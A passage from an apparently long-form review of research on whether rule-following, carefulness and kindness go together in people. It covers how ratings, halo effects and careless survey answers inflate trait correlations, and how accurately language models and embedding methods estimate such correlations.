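Some of this cluster is openly hostile. The driving questionnaire includes aggressive violations, such as sounding the horn to show annoyance, alongside ordinary ones such as speeding. *Impulsive and Self-Regulatory Processes in Risky Driving Among Young People* combines the two into one score because earlier research suggested that they can reflect one factor. At work, acts against the employer and acts against coworkers correlated at about .62, as the previous section reported. These links between breaking rules and treating people badly are fairly strong, but they concern people's usual conduct, and a single act is much weaker evidence.

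The classic evidence on single acts comes from *Studies in Deceit* (1928), in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children could change their answers while marking their own tests, exaggerate their athletic results, peep during party games or keep coins used in a puzzle. A child who copied answers on one test was quite likely to do so on a similar test, but correlations between different kinds of situation were mostly around .2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of separate habits, each tied to particular circumstances.

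Later researchers drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests in 1963 and found that one general factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation. Others pointed out that a single test is a very short measure of a child's honesty, much like a questionnaire with one question. If any two situations correlate at r, the total from k situations should correlate with the total from another k at

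k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If behavior in single situations correlates at .2, totals from five situations correlate at .56, totals from ten at .71 and totals from twenty at .83. The children were therefore consistent on average but unpredictable from one occasion to the next. De Winter and colleagues found the same effect in drivers. Violations correlated with self-reported accidents at .14 within single surveys, but at .24 when they combined four surveys of the same people.

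Both readings fit the data, but they answer different questions. The totals are the evidence on whether honest and dishonest characters exist, while the correlation of .2 is the figure for predicting one dishonest act from a different one. Thielmann and colleagues found consistency in repeated lying for money, but this doesn't conflict with the correlation of .2, because their participants faced the same kind of temptation each time.

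### Are rule-followers kinder?

Most real rules protect somebody, so people may follow them out of concern for others. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) removed that motive by using a rule with no purpose. Each participant moved a circle across a screen towards a finishing line, past a red traffic light. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, but there was no penalty for ignoring it, and nobody else gained or lost.

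In the basic version, 70% of participants waited. When participants first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% did. People who obeyed the rule and waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. The links between Big Five scores and waiting were very small and followed no pattern. Patient people and people prone to shame were more likely to wait.

In a further experiment, Gächter and colleagues gave the rule a purpose by cancelling a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross if a participant jumped the light. The share of people who broke the rule fell from 45%, when it protected nobody, to 39%. Concern for the charity seems to have held back only about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have broken the rule. A 90% chance of losing their earnings for a violation had a larger effect, reducing the share to 22%.

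Participants also complied less when they saw others jump the light. Seeing one other person jump it in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. When six people all jumped it, compliance was 55%, compared with 77% for participants who saw nobody. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, also found that examples of rule-breaking led to more of it. Some of the difference between rule-followers and rule-breakers therefore comes from what they have just seen other people do.

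Whether people follow a pointless rule can help to show how generous they are. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*, asked 1,090 people in five countries to sort balls into two buckets. A ball in the yellow bucket earned 10 cents and a ball in the blue one earned 5, but the rule was to use the blue bucket. Some participants also made decisions that affected other people's money.

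| Country | People | Behavior compared with rule-following | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70 | Giving money to a stranger | .51 |
| Netherlands | 44 | Giving money to a stranger | .42 |
| Italy | 118 | Choosing the less selfish of two ways to split money | .41 |
| Turkey | 128 | Paying into a shared fund | .22 |
| Canada | 66 | Giving money to a stranger | .06 |

The pooled correlation for giving in the three countries that used the same game was .31. The American and Canadian results differ by more than chance would easily produce, for no obvious reason. The Turkish result is partly a repeat of the first task, because the Turkish instructions included a rule that people should pay in everything.

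Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the link without assuming that rule-followers care more about other people. In their view, people differ in how much they dislike breaking a norm, and generosity follows when the norm is to share. Suppose someone has $2 to divide with a stranger and keeps x of it. If the norm is an even split, a simple version of their model gives the person's satisfaction as

U = x − φ × (x − 1)²,

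where φ measures how much breaking the norm bothers them. The best choice is to keep 1 + 1/(2φ) dollars, up to the full $2. A person with φ = 5 keeps $1.10, one with φ = 1 keeps $1.50, and anyone at 0.5 or below keeps everything. Now suppose that the person has earned the money and the norm is that earners keep it. The penalty becomes φ × (2 − x)², and everyone keeps $2 whatever their φ. The most scrupulous rule-followers are then exactly as selfish as everyone else.

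Their earlier experiments, in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2015), fit this account. The researchers measured how long each person waited at a series of pointless traffic lights, then had groups play a game in which everyone gains if everyone contributes. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers soon collapsed. In mixed groups, however, rule-following did not predict how much a person gave. Rule-followers apparently cooperated as long as the others did. In another game, rule-followers turned down low offers more readily, which cost both players money, so strict adherence to a fairness norm can make people harsher as well as more generous.

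The 2018 experiments raise one doubt about this explanation. Rule-followers and rule-breakers agreed that an even split was the most appropriate choice, but the rule-breakers saw less wrong with selfish splits. They may have been excusing their own behavior, or they may have held a weaker norm against selfishness from the start. If their norm was weaker, their lower giving reflects different values as well as less respect for rules.

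### When the rules demand harm

Following rules usually serves good conduct because rules usually exist to prevent harm, and even rigid rules can do this. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that societies use rigid rules to deal with ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate. For example, a driver who must always stop at a red light can't excuse running it by saying the road looked clear. A driver who follows the rule behaves safely without having to be kind or wise.

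The same respect for rules does damage when whoever sets them wants something harmful. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's terms, a person will carry out a cruel instruction if breaking the rule bothers them more than hurting the victim does. A conscientious person may be as reluctant to hurt anyone as others are, but find it harder to disobey.

Stanley Milgram studied this conflict in the 1960s by having an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. A French team later moved the procedure to a television studio. Participants believed they were helping to test a quiz show, and the host told them to shock a contestant after each wrong answer, in steps from 20 to 460 volts. The contestant was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants heard him cry out, beg to stop and finally fall silent. When they hesitated, the host told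 them to go on. In the standard version, 81% continued to the end.

Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, telephoned the participants about eight months later for a supposedly unrelated opinion poll and gave 66 of them a Big Five questionnaire. More conscientious people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of .34), and so had more agreeable people (.26). The other three traits made no detectable difference. People who placed themselves further to the political left had given weaker shocks.

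In the laboratory studies of aggression, where participants chose the punishment themselves, more agreeable people punished less. In the studio, where a host gave the orders, more agreeable people and more conscientious people punished more severely. Bègue and colleagues suggest that both traits make people receptive to what others expect of them. Agreeable people also dislike upsetting others, so they may have obeyed to avoid upsetting the host, who stood nearby.

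The study is too small to settle how strong the correlations are. They could plausibly be anywhere from .11 to .54 for conscientiousness and from .03 to .47 for agreeableness. The researchers combined three versions with 69 people in total, of whom only about 16 refused to finish, so the correlations depend heavily on a few refusals. Taking part might also have changed how people described themselves, although eight months is a long time for such an effect to last.

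Other evidence is mixed. When Milgram and Alan Elms compared obedient and defiant volunteers in 1966, the obedient ones scored higher on a scale of social responsibility, which fits the French result. But Bègue and colleagues also cite a 2012 experiment in which people could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it, and no standard personality measure distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. The large traffic-light experiments found almost no link between conscientiousness and obeying a rule when nobody was there to insist on it. Conscientious people may be more obedient only when an authority is present and pressing them. In the version of the quiz show where the host left the stage early, only two of the seven participants continued to the end.

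## How much of the human pattern comes from how people are judged and surveyed?

Some of the human pattern comes from how people are judged and surveyed, and the share is largest when one person supplies both scores. People who rate others fill gaps in their knowledge with beliefs about which traits go together, and they let their general liking or dislike of the person affect each answer. Some survey respondents don't read the questions. These habits can create a correlation between two questionnaires even if the traits are unrelated. They have much less influence on driving logs or reported die rolls.

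### Beliefs that fill the gaps

In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch read students a list of traits describing an unnamed person: intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Other students heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". About nine in ten of those who heard "warm" thought the person was generous, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who heard "cold". But almost everyone in both groups thought the person was reliable and honest, so the students' implicit personality theories linked warmth to generosity but not to every good quality.

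Twenty years later, the psychologists Passini and Norman asked students to rate classmates they had spent less than 15 minutes with and had not spoken to. The ratings fell into the same five groups as ratings by people who knew each other well. These groups were an early version of the Big Five. The students had not seen enough behavior to discover this pattern, so most of it must have come from their existing beliefs about which traits go together. Those beliefs could still have been correct. A student who has noticed that tidy friends tend to be punctual can reasonably expect the same of a tidy stranger.

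The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that such beliefs are largely wrong. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate others from memory assume that two behaviors occur in the same people because the words for them have similar meanings. In a 1979 review of seven studies, they compared correlations between behaviors that observers recorded on the spot, correlations between later ratings of the same behaviors from memory, and judgments of how similar the behavior labels were in meaning. According to Romer and Revelle's (1984) summary in *Personality Traits*, the pattern of correlations in the memory ratings closely matched the similarities in meaning (.75 on average) but only weakly matched the pattern in the recorded behavior (.25).

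Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp shows how large the gap can be between correlations in recorded behavior and correlations in later ratings. Romer and Revelle reprint both sets of correlations for five of the behaviors.

| Pair of behaviors | Correlation in on-the-spot records | Correlation in later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Boasting of exploits; loud delight or disapproval | .52 | .67 |
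| Boasting of exploits; talking to counselors more than necessary | .05 | .61 |
| Boasting of exploits; talking a lot at the table | .20 | .66 |
| Loud delight or disapproval; talking a lot at the table | .08 | .92 |
| Average of all ten pairs | .16 | .76 |

Judging by the ratings, the camp seems to contain outgoing boys and quiet boys, but in the records a boy who was loud in one way was only slightly more likely to be loud in another.

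Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne replied in 1979 that the records might be at fault. They pointed out that how strongly behaviors correlate depends on how researchers define them, and that counting acts does not adequately measure a complex trait. Shweder and D'Andrade called this "true but beside the point", because they were testing memory and needed a simple count of what happened to compare it with.

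Romer and Revelle pointed out that the counts were flawed because observers usually chose only the label that best fitted each act. An observer who records a remark as "advises" does not also record it as "suggests", so two nearly identical behaviors look unrelated. In Shweder and D'Andrade's own 1980 study of a videotaped family, advising and suggesting had a rank correlation of zero in the counts and .51 in the ratings.

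To test this explanation, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 one-line descriptions of eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked the best of eight trait labels for each description, and the other four rated each description on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the men from memory. For the students who picked one label, the match between the pattern of correlations in their memory ratings and the pattern in their first answers was only .45, much as in the older studies. For those who rated all eight traits, it was .91. Memory therefore added little to the pattern already present in the first ratings.

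The experiment is tiny, and it used trait words to describe consistent fictional people, whereas real observers see mixed behavior. It also doesn't show whether the first impression was accurate. *Correlational bias in observer ratings* (Berman and Kenny, 1976) found that raters' assumptions about which traits go together biased immediate ratings as well as delayed ones. The size of the bias was the same whatever the actual correlation. If raters' assumptions add .3, for example, two unrelated traits appear to correlate at .3, and traits that correlate at .2 appear to correlate at .5. Such ratings still rank the pairs correctly but exaggerate each positive correlation.

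Block expected that averaging over several raters would correct the problem. Berman and Kenny (1977), in *Correlational bias*, rejected this. Averaging removes errors that differ between raters, but not a belief that all the raters share.

Semin and Greenslade argue in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning affects ratings made from memory when the items are trait adjectives, but not when they are verbs for particular acts. On this view, "careless" and "unkind" are more likely to merge in a rater's memory than "left the door unlocked" and "insulted a colleague".

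Evidence contradicts the claim that personality traits exist only in observers' heads. Questionnaire scores predict behavior that no rater's beliefs could produce, such as how fast people drive and whether they lie about a die roll. But there is good evidence that ratings make traits look more strongly correlated with each other than behavior does.

### The pull of a good or bad impression

Two words needn't be similar in meaning for ratings of them to correlate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, and most words for describing people express approval or disapproval, which gives it plenty to work on. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, set out how it produces a correlation. If liking is the only thing that two ratings have in common, then

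correlation between the ratings = effect of liking on the first × effect of liking on the second,

with all the variables in standard units. Suppose that liking someone raises ratings of their carefulness by .4 and lowers ratings of their cruelty by .5. The two ratings will then correlate at −.20, even if careful people are exactly as cruel as everyone else.

Leising and colleagues list other reasons why ratings correlate. Two traits may share a cause, or one may lead to the other, as when a person who gets into fights keeps losing jobs. Two words may describe the same facts. "Punctual" and "reliable", for example, both depend on how late someone usually arrives. Raters also differ in how readily they agree with any statement. A single correlation usually reflects several of these, and its size doesn't show how much each contributes.

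This ambiguity led to a long dispute over a general factor of personality. In 2007, Janek Musek found that one factor linked all the Big Five traits in three samples of self-reports. People high on it described themselves as conscientious, agreeable, outgoing, open and calm, and were also more satisfied with life. Some researchers think the factor is a real disposition, much like general intelligence. Others think it mostly reflects how favorably people describe themselves.

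Several experiments and reanalyses that Leising and colleagues review favor the second interpretation. When Bäckström and Björklund reworded questionnaire items to sound less good or bad, the share of variation in total scores that the general factor explained fell from 53% to 27%. Pettersson and colleagues had people describe themselves with sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" grouped with "modest", because both words are compliments. If the general factor reflected behavior, "assertive" should have grouped with "overbearing".

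Ratings from several people provide a further test, because two acquaintances of the same person see some of the same behavior but form their own opinions. Chang and colleagues combined 45 samples that included both self-ratings and ratings by others.

| Who rated the two traits | Average correlation between different traits |
|---|---|
| The same acquaintance rated both | .16 |
| Two different acquaintances rated one each | .04 |
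| The person rated one and an acquaintance rated the other | .03 |

The drop from .16 to .04 overstates the effect of halo, because acquaintances also disagree about what a person is like. If two acquaintances' ratings of the same trait correlate at .4, even two traits that always occurred together would correlate at only .4 across acquaintances. An observed .04 would then correspond to a real correlation of .04 / .4, or .10, and somewhat over a third of the original .16 would come from the rater. These figures are averages over all pairs of traits, and some pairs have stronger links.

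In 2009, Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, combined both sides of the dispute in one model. It has a halo factor that affects all five traits and two narrower factors that John Digman had proposed in 1997. Alpha connects conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and beta connects extraversion and openness. In the model's simplest form,

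correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness = (halo's effects on the two, multiplied) + (alpha's effects on the two, multiplied).

If all four effects were .4, the correlation would be .16 + .16 = .32, and half of it would come from halo. Conscientiousness and openness do not share alpha or beta, so only halo would make them correlate. Comparing different raters can separate alpha from halo, because raters should agree about alpha if it describes the person and disagree about halo if it describes their own opinions.

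Anusic and colleagues found this pattern in four data sets. Raters agreed moderately about alpha and beta, while halo was mostly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, halo correlated strongly with self-esteem, a person's general opinion of themselves. Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop the model, describes it in *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) as a compromise that followed a battle with a reviewer who defended the higher-order factors.

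The model is relevant to carelessness and malice because conscientiousness and agreeableness are both part of alpha. Careful people do seem to be somewhat kinder, and other people can see it. But a self-report correlation such as the .27 that Wilmot and colleagues used also includes some halo, so the link between the traits themselves may be weaker.

A general good impression of someone is partly accurate. Raters may like the person because of something real, and some people make a good impression on nearly everyone. One suggestion in the literature is that a general factor partly reflects how much problems of any kind have disrupted a person's life. If so, people who score badly on everything may have hardship in common rather than bad character.

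### When respondents don't read the questions

*Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a review from SIOP, the American society for work psychology, estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show notable carelessness. *Insufficient Effort Responding* (Huang, Liu and Bowling, 2015) showed that carelessness can act as a confound and create correlations. Researchers had long assumed that it only weakens correlations by adding random error. The risk of creating correlations arises when the average answer is far from the middle of the scale, as *Insufficient Effort Survey Responding* (McGonagle, Huang and Walsh, 2016) explains.

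Suppose a survey asks about two rare behaviors, such as stealing from an employer and hurting an animal, with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). 95% of people answer honestly, with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on each item, and their answers to the two items are unrelated. The other 5% click at random, so their answers to each item have an average of 3 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2.

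The random clickers score 1.8 points higher than everyone else on both items. This gap creates a covariance, the raw measure of how two scores move together, of

.05 × .95 × 1.8 × 1.8 = .154.

The variance of each item combines the spread among honest people, the spread among random clickers and the gap between the two groups:

.95 × 0.25 + .05 × 2 + .154 = .491.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or .154 / .491 = .31. Theft and cruelty are unrelated among the people who read the questions and among those who didn't, so this medium-sized correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups.

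The next table varies the honest average and the share of careless respondents, and keeps everything else the same.

| Average honest answer | False r with 1% careless | With 5% careless | With 15% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | .11 | .31 | .45 |
| 2.0 | .04 | .12 | .20 |
| 2.5 | .01 | .03 | .06 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Longer questionnaires don't stop careless answers from creating correlations. Random answers to ten items average close to 3, which separates careless respondents more clearly from honest ones. If 5% of respondents are careless and the honest ones average 1.2, two ten-item scales would correlate at .38 or more.

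The same process can produce a false link between low conscientiousness and misconduct. Most people describe themselves as dependable, so random answers make a person look both less conscientious and more antisocial than average. If honest answers to a conscientiousness item average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 5% of respondents answer at random, the item would have a correlation of −.14 with the theft item. An artifact of this size would matter, because the observed correlations between conscientiousness and different kinds of self-reported misconduct were mostly between −.15 and −.35.

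Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, found the effect in real data. They gave 386 people recruited online several psychiatric questionnaires and a learning game, in which they had to work out which of three options gave a reward most often. To catch inattentive people, each questionnaire included a statement that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse, such as having competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics. 85 people (22%) failed this check.

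These 85 careless respondents appeared to have far more of the rare symptoms. Their average score for hypomania (abnormally high mood and energy) was 10.2, compared with 3.9 for everyone else. They scored about the same as others on a scale where middling answers were common. Excluding them lowered the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold for hypomania from 13% to 4%, close to the roughly 5% found in general population surveys.

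The careless respondents also tended to play the game badly, so symptoms appeared to correlate with poor learning. Many of these correlations disappeared when Zorowitz and colleagues removed the people who had failed a trap question. Removing the same number of people at random left a pattern much closer to the original, so the smaller sample does not explain the change. Removing people who played no better than chance, the most common check in such studies, made little difference. But in a second study, with 393 people and a harder game, either check was enough.

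A bigger sample makes this problem worse because it reduces random error without removing the false correlation. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of .12 among 100 people as chance, but among 1,000 people it looks like a solid finding.

Careless answering can affect more than correlations between two questionnaires. *Confounding Effects of Insufficient Effort Responding Across Survey Sources* examines this problem in studies that use personality to predict job performance. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalysed studies that linked psychiatric traits to people's confidence in their own decisions. They conclude that inattention and a habit of choosing high or low numbers on any scale may together account for much of the link.

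Trap questions are an imperfect remedy in research on conscientiousness. People who click through a survey may be careless in general, so removing them may remove some of the least conscientious people in the sample. Zorowitz and colleagues checked whether traps might similarly exclude depressed people by placing them in questionnaires for diagnosed patients. The patients failed in 22% of 45 sessions, and healthy volunteers failed in 30% of 20 sessions. This is somewhat reassuring for depression, but the groups were small and the result provides little evidence about conscientiousness.

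*Careless Responding* reviewed studies with paid online samples in two leading psychology journals and found that most did little or no screening for careless responses. It also reanalyzed data from three high-profile articles whose researchers had screened carefully. Without that screening, many of their effects would have come out too large, sometimes dramatically so.

### Trait links in text and in people

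Language models learn about character mainly from descriptions, which resemble ratings more than behavior logs. Most texts present a person from one writer's point of view, so the writer's liking or dislike can affect every trait mentioned. Averaging independent accounts of the same person could remove some of this halo effect, but many people in the training text appear only once, and averaging would not remove beliefs that all the writers share.

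Fiction has even less to keep it accurate, because a novelist chooses all of a character's traits, while Passini and Norman's students at least had a real person in front of them. A novelist can exaggerate the usual pattern, as with the careless, cruel villain, or reverse it, as with the meticulous murderer, so how much fiction exaggerates any particular link has to be measured.

The summer camp study shows how far ratings could mislead a model. A model trained only on the observers' later ratings would estimate that the boys' behaviors correlated at about .76, and it would predict further ratings well. A model trained on the on-the-spot records would estimate .16. Some of the difference comes from the one-label rule that Romer and Revelle criticised, so neither number is the true correlation. But the human writing that language models are trained on contains far more material like the ratings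 than like the records.

Models also learn from published psychology, which includes some of the correlations that careless respondents inflated. When someone asks how strongly two traits correlate, a model could accurately repeat one of these inflated figures.

For the same reasons, human questionnaire data are an uncertain standard for judging models. The correlation between conscientiousness and workplace deviance was −.37 when people reported their own deviance, but only −.22 when others rated it. A model that reproduced the −.37 would match people's self-reports, but it might exaggerate how strongly conscientiousness is related to their conduct. A model correlation of −.60 would be much stronger than either human figure.

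## Can language models estimate how strongly human traits correlate?

Language models can estimate these correlations fairly well. When researchers asked two models from 2024 how strongly people's answers to pairs of personality questions correlate, the models' estimates were more accurate than those of most individual psychologists. But their average error was about half as large as a typical correlation between conscientiousness and misconduct. The models were also predicting how people describe themselves, which sometimes differs from how they behave.

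### Models against psychologists and laypeople

*AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model estimates of 249 correlations. Each is between two statements from a large personality questionnaire, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". A third of the correlations were below −.2, a third were above .2, and the rest fell in between. The researchers asked 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and behavioral science to estimate about 30 correlations each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each estimated all 249 three times.

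The study also tested PersonalityMap, a neural network built only to predict such correlations. It comes from Spark Wave, a company where at least one of the study's researchers works. The network was trained on the correlations for about 992,000 pairs of questions, and none of the test statements appeared in its training data.

In the table, a model beats an academic if its error is smaller on more than half of the pairs the academic estimated.

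| Who estimated | Average error of one person or one run | Share of academics beaten | Correlation between median estimates and measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | – | .88 |
| Academics | .20 | – | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | 70% | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | 86% | .80 |
| PersonalityMap | .07 | 99% | .91 |

Taking the median estimate for each pair made people much more accurate as a group because it cancelled many individual mistakes. Without pooling, laypeople's estimates correlated with the measured values at .68 and academics' at .70. The two language models gained little from pooling because three runs of one model give nearly the same answers. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times with more randomness, its medians tracked the measured values about as well as PersonalityMap did.

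The two measures of accuracy can give conflicting results because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the estimates. Suppose three pairs of traits truly correlate at .3, .1 and −.1. Guesses of .9, .3 and −.3 exaggerate every link threefold and have an average error of .33, yet they correlate perfectly with the truth. Guesses of .1, .2 and −.1 have an average error of only .1, but their correlation with the truth is .65. A model's estimates can therefore correlate highly with human data even if they amplify the links.

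Laypeople tended to overstate positive correlations and understate negative ones, so their estimates were too high in both cases. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, and Claude 3 Opus showed the reverse. A model that amplified all trait correlations would overstate both positive and negative ones. A model with errors like GPT-4o's may answer differently depending on how the question is worded. It would tend to overstate the positive correlation between carelessness and cruelty but understate the equivalent negative correlation between carefulness and cruelty.

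An average error of .11 to .14 matters little for two statements that correlate at .6, but it matters more for conscientiousness and antisocial behavior, which had an observed correlation of −.24. An error of .14 could put the estimate at −.10, which is nearly negligible, or at −.38, which is stronger than the link between agreeableness and antisocial behavior.

### Newer models and new questions

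GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were released in the first half of 2024, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to today's leading models. Most later studies used different tasks or smaller models.

In any such test, a model may remember the answers rather than estimate them. Schoenegger and colleagues could not find the individual correlations in public sources, but they could not rule out that the models had seen the data. A model might also recognise which traits two statements are meant to measure and recall the published correlation between those traits. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that language models readily match established questionnaire items to the right trait, with average scores from .69 to .83, where 1 is perfect.

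Newly written questions avoid much of this problem. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment by Monsa, Zohar and Arzy in which GPT-4 wrote two personality questionnaires, one from a psychiatric manual and one from an astrology textbook. GPT-4 also estimated how answers to the questions would be related. Its estimates correlated with 600 people's results at .74 for the psychiatric items and .69 for the astrological ones. People's answers to the astrological items did not follow the textbook's grouping of personalities by element, so GPT-4 probably didn't succeed just by adopting the book's theory.

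Some evidence suggests that models infer too many connections. In an experiment in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models judged which of two abstract groups was responsible for a behavior. The models were more likely than people to attribute uncommon behavior to the less common group. Most of the models also rated ambiguous events as more strongly connected than people did. However, these tasks concern groups and events, and a model that makes such mistakes with unfamiliar material could still give good estimates for well-studied traits.

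### From wording to a predicted correlation

Correlations can also be predicted without asking a model anything, by comparing the wording of the questions. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, start with a language model that converts each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

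similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇₆₈b₇₆₈) / (length of a × length of b).

For lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or .96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The simplest method uses the similarity as the predicted correlation.

That method has trouble with opposites because it mostly picks up shared topics. The model that Hommel and Arslan started from gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of .32 with "I make friends easily" and .35 with "I keep in the background", since all three sentences are about socialising. The method also picks up shared words, so "I often feel blue" was nearly as similar to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (.28).

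Hommel and Arslan corrected these faults in two rounds of training. They first trained the model to give contradictory sentences a negative similarity, using about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as contradictory, neutral or compatible. They then trained it on real correlations between survey answers, using 74,339 pairs of items. The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, uses the cosine between two items' embeddings as its predicted correlation. To compare two scales, it averages the embeddings of each scale's items, after reversing the items that count against the trait, and takes the cosine of the two averages.

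The researchers tested the model on 30,135 new pairs of items, with answers from 387 people. After the extra training, its predictions correlated with the measured values at .59 for single items, up from .33, and at .83 for whole scales, up from .50. Accuracy was highest for items about work and lowest for social attitudes.

These predictions are still imprecise for weak correlations. Hommel and Arslan estimate that a predicted positive correlation between two scales is about as accurate as a survey of 20 people, which has a margin of error of roughly .44. A predicted negative correlation is about as accurate as a survey of 80, which has a margin of roughly .22. A predicted correlation of −.24 between conscientiousness and antisocial behavior would therefore barely be distinguishable from zero. The model also overpredicts positive correlations, which made up 67% of its predictions but 59%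 of the measured correlations.

Wulff and Mata (2025) use embeddings to find scales that measure the same thing under different names, or different things under the same name. This can reveal when two traits correlate because their definitions overlap. An early version of their work used an OpenAI model without extra training, and its estimates correlated only .22 with the measured correlations between items. According to Hommel and Arslan, later training brought its accuracy close to SurveyBot3000's for the strength of correlations, but not for their sign.

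Newer embedding models still handle opposites poorly. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) applied one such model to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 874,434 people had answered. Across pairs of statements, similarity in meaning correlated with similarity in answers at .46. But statements from opposite ends of the same trait had an average similarity in meaning of .58, almost the same as statements about different traits (.57).

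### Knowledge of people or of words?

People have words for the traits they notice in each other, and texts describe which traits occur together. A language model could learn these facts about people and use them to predict correlations between questionnaire answers. But it could also predict that answers to two questions correlate because the questions mean nearly the same thing, which requires no knowledge of character.

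The second explanation has strong support in workplace surveys. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, used early text-analysis methods to compare the meanings of survey questions. Yanitski and Westbury report that the similarity of two questions explained 47% to 79% of the variation in how strongly their answers correlated. *What are we really measuring?* treats this as a serious problem for psychological scales, because a program without a mind can reproduce patterns that researchers attribute to people's minds. But the same methods explained almost none of the variation in a personality questionnaire. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because such questionnaires sample a wider range of behavior. Later methods have done better on them, so the failure may be partly due to the crude early technique.

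Similarity in meaning also misses correlations that come from how people live. Yanitski and Westbury cite a Japanese study in which insomnia and physical symptoms grouped together in people's answers but not in the wording of the questions. The symptoms probably occur together for bodily reasons. Feraco and Toffalini (2025) point out more generally in *SEMbeddings* that language models cannot directly detect the social, environmental or genetic causes of a correlation. The models can learn about such correlations only if people have written about them.

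Models seem to have learned some of these links. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) found that GPT-4o could recreate correlations between attitudes even on dissimilar topics. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that role-playing models predict correlations between scales much better than similarity in meaning does. SurveyBot3000's improvement after training is weaker evidence, because some of the gain comes from handling negation better and ignoring words like "often".

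In the *Peer Review File* for the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, a reviewer suggested that the models' errors might be small partly because the models reproduce the biases of self-reports. The researchers agreed that this was possible, but replied that those biases are part of what the models were asked to predict.

A better test would ask models to predict results that don't depend on how people describe themselves. One such result is the very weak link between conscientiousness and lying for money. A model that relied on the meaning of "dutiful" and "dishonest" would probably predict a stronger link. The test would be convincing only if it used unpublished results, since a model could have been trained on the published ones.

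### Carelessness and cruelty

Wording predicts answers about antisocial behavior better than answers about other mental health problems. *Natural Language Semantics Encode Key Dimensions of Psychopathology* (Martin Lopez, Joyner and Thompson, 2024) compared embeddings with people's answers to three mental health questionnaires. The correlation was .57 for a questionnaire about antisocial and impulsive behavior, .28 for one about personality disorders and .26 for one about problems such as anxiety and depression. Even at .57, wording accounts for only about a third of the variation between pairs of items, and the result doesn't show whether the predicted links were too strong.

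Language models seem to rarely get the direction of a clear link wrong. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) used an earlier language model to estimate correlations between trait adjectives. Among the correlations that were statistically significant in human ratings, only 3.0% had the opposite sign in the model. This figure leaves out pairs that are unrelated in people, where a model could most easily invent a link.

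Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, instead of asking it for estimates. For each of 385 traits, they had the model write responses in character for both ends of the trait, such as kind and cruel. The difference between the model's average activity at each end gave a direction for that trait. They calculated how closely each pair of directions aligned, then compared the results with the correlations between traits in volunteers' ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters.

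The two patterns matched at .77, or .71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. Most of the variation among the model's trait directions lay along two dimensions, one mainly for competence (such as diligent versus lazy) and the other for warmth (such as kind versus cruel). The model doesn't seem to reduce character to a single scale from good to bad, which fits Asch's finding that people don't link warmth to every good quality.

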